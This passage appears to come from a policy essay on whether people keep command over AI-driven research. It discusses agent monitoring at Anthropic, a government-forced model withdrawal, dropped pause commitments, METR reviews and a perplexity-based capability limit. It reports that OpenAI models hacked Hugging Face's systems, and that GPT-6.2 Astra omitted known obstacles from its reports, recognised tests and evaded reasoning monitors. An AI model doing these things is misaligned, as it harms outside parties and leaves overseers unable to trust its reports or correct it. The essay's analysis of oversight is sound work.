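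Other staff have the same problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. This is a share of sessions, not staff hours, but it suggests that managing agents is becoming a larger part of the job.

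Business Today reports that the agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead attributes 80 percent of session delays to this waiting. On either account, human attention is the main constraint, which is what we would expect from the argument about review.

Anthropic has handed most of the monitoring to software. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Another system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those.

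Spending ten minutes on each flagged record would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. If software passes on only 50 records a week, a few people can investigate each one properly, but this helps only if the software selects the right ones. As with the classifier that replaced permission prompts, the reviewers need to test the software by planting records that it should pass on.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, worries about competition. His concern is compatible with Barak's view, because Barak describes what people can do if they have enough time, and competition gives companies a reason not to allow them that time. A company could run fewer agents so that its staff could read more of each one's output, but it would expect a rival with laxer rules to overtake it.

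### What command requires

People can be in command of AI research without keeping up with 30,000 agents, but someone must have the authority to decide, enough information to decide well, a working means to stop the system, and the will to use it.

If any one of these fails, the others can become useless. The ministers responsible for Robodebt had the authority and means to stop it but not the will, and Knight Capital's staff had the means but too little information.

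In 2024 the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, ran a Delphi study on governing highly capable AI, in which experts could see one another's answers and revise their own. Seventy percent of respondents gave an off switch the highest ratings.

People can't be in command of an AI system without an off switch, but having one doesn't help them decide when to use it. Using it also becomes more disruptive as people come to rely on the system. A company whose agents work six hours for every hour its staff work would halt much of its research by switching them off.

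### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the legal background.

Anthropic was able to cut off its customers because it runs its models on computers that it owns or rents. Nobody could have recalled a model this way if people had already downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

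The government was also willing to act, though most of the burden fell on Anthropic, which lost the use of its best products, and on its customers, who had to use weaker models or go elsewhere. Nineteen days is too short to show whether a government would keep a model off the market for a year while businesses complained.

Its authority was less clear. An executive order that same month had called for a "voluntary framework" for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Commerce Department instead used powers meant for controlling exports, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice. The government can still stop a model using improvised authority, but companies can't tell in advance what will lead it to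 do so, and a later administration may decide not to use that authority.

In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned something during those 19 days that justified restoring the models.

The case is a real use of command, but a government that controls releases doesn't control what a company does with a model before release, including using it to speed up the design of its successor. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. The company finished training three of them between July, when its withdrawn models returned, and October.

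OpenAI exercised command inside its own laboratory that summer by pausing some training after it discovered that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI had the authority, the means and evidently the will to intervene, but it learned of the hack too late to prevent it. The staff time it recorded for safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, and grew faster after OpenAI responded to the incident. Trading firms also tended to tighten their limits after an expensive mistake.

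### The promise to pause

A company can try to ensure that it will be willing to stop development by promising in advance to do so under stated conditions. Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to slow or stop development if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks, whatever its competitors did. It removed these commitments in February 2026.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had criticized the change. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it raises the industry's standards by showing that developers can build AI responsibly. He says this works much better if the company is at the frontier.

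A serious argument against one careful company pausing alone is that dangerous models may arrive almost as soon, from less careful developers. But the same reasoning can justify continuing at any level of risk, as long as a rival seems worse. It is also the argument that competition removes human checks, made this time by a company that takes the danger seriously.

Critics see the removal as a sign that Anthropic becomes less cautious when caution requires sacrifice. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision. Signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. Calvin also objects that Anthropic's second, weaker framework has no binding rules on how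 the company uses models internally.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has made choices that put it at a disadvantage without being forced to. It had a new class of models, called Mythos, in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. The delay is good evidence that the company still had some willingness to hold back after the promise was gone. But it delayed the models' release, and a model begins to affect AI research before it is released.

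Anthropic has the same authority, information and means to stop as it had before it removed the promise. But its leaders must now find the will to stop at the time, when stopping would upset customers and, since the company's stock market listing in November, shareholders. The old promise was still weaker than a law, because Anthropic could remove it. A promise to pause if the other leading companies do the same would meet Amodei's objection about rivals, but someone would have to verify that they had paused.

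### What anyone outside can know

The companies hold most of the evidence on which a decision to stop depends. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It acknowledges, as a limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour during tests weaker evidence.

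In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also guessed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

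A model's limited capability protects people only until a more capable model replaces it. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it is also losing this protection twice as fast. This is a form of drift, because it can happen without any manager relaxing a rule. To keep the risk constant, the company would have to improve its safeguards and its ability to detect misalignment as fast as it improves the models.

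Anthropic has set a point by which it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Rodriguez describes this as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic did not believe it had reached this point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

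The public can't check who is right. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, data on training and about 15 interviews with key staff, in exchange for the right to redact anything. It then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That fear is reasonable for a company with rivals, but it means competition limits what outsiders can learn as well as how long staff can spend on review. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

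Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the company still decides whether to grant such access, which leaves METR with far less independence than bank examiners are expected to have. A bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the result, but METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its next review, even if that has not affected its conclusions so far.

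As AI models get better at research, they may also become poorer sources of information about it, so a manager who relies on an agent's own summary could know less about the work. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, describes tests in which the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning.

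### A shared limit and how to measure it

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would evolve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

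This would be a preset limit on the development of AI itself. It would apply to every company in the agreement, so none would fall behind the others by respecting it. But unlike a limit on the value of a share order, it would need a measure of how capable a model is.

OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and the passage has N pieces, then

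perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing at random among four options. A better model has a lower perplexity. A company can measure perplexity before it trains the model to follow instructions or carry out tasks, which would give people an early warning.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful results. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity score.

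OpenAI's record supports Kaplan on this point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity could have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. A company could make its base model slightly worse at predicting the test text while leaving its useful abilities intact. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing scores, because they divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 80. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of 4^(100/80), or about 5.7. Measuring per character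 would solve that problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

These objections apply to using perplexity by itself, not to having a shared limit. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of finished models and a measure of how much AI speeds up their research. Publishing the figures has already given outsiders better information.

The proposal is weaker on authority. Somebody has to decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows why it should not be the company itself. The agreement also depends on who joins. When Amodei called for a broader slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang did not. Ghaffary reports that President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new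 rules. Without a government behind it, the agreement would last only as long as every important member preferred it to racing ahead.

### The Manchester Compact

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

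The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact, since its members include the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are. But a compact among governments gives nobody the authority to stop a model unless national laws do. Britain has no dedicated AI law yet, and Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham has indicated international principles should come first. If other governments also wait for the principles before they legislate, the compact could delay the laws needed to enforce it.

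The outline describes no way to stop a system, and the American government's hostility to new rules makes a strong commitment unlikely for now. Disclosure and independent checks are more achievable. They could matter a great deal if they cover models that companies use only internally, because a government can't order a company to stop using a model that officials don't know exists.
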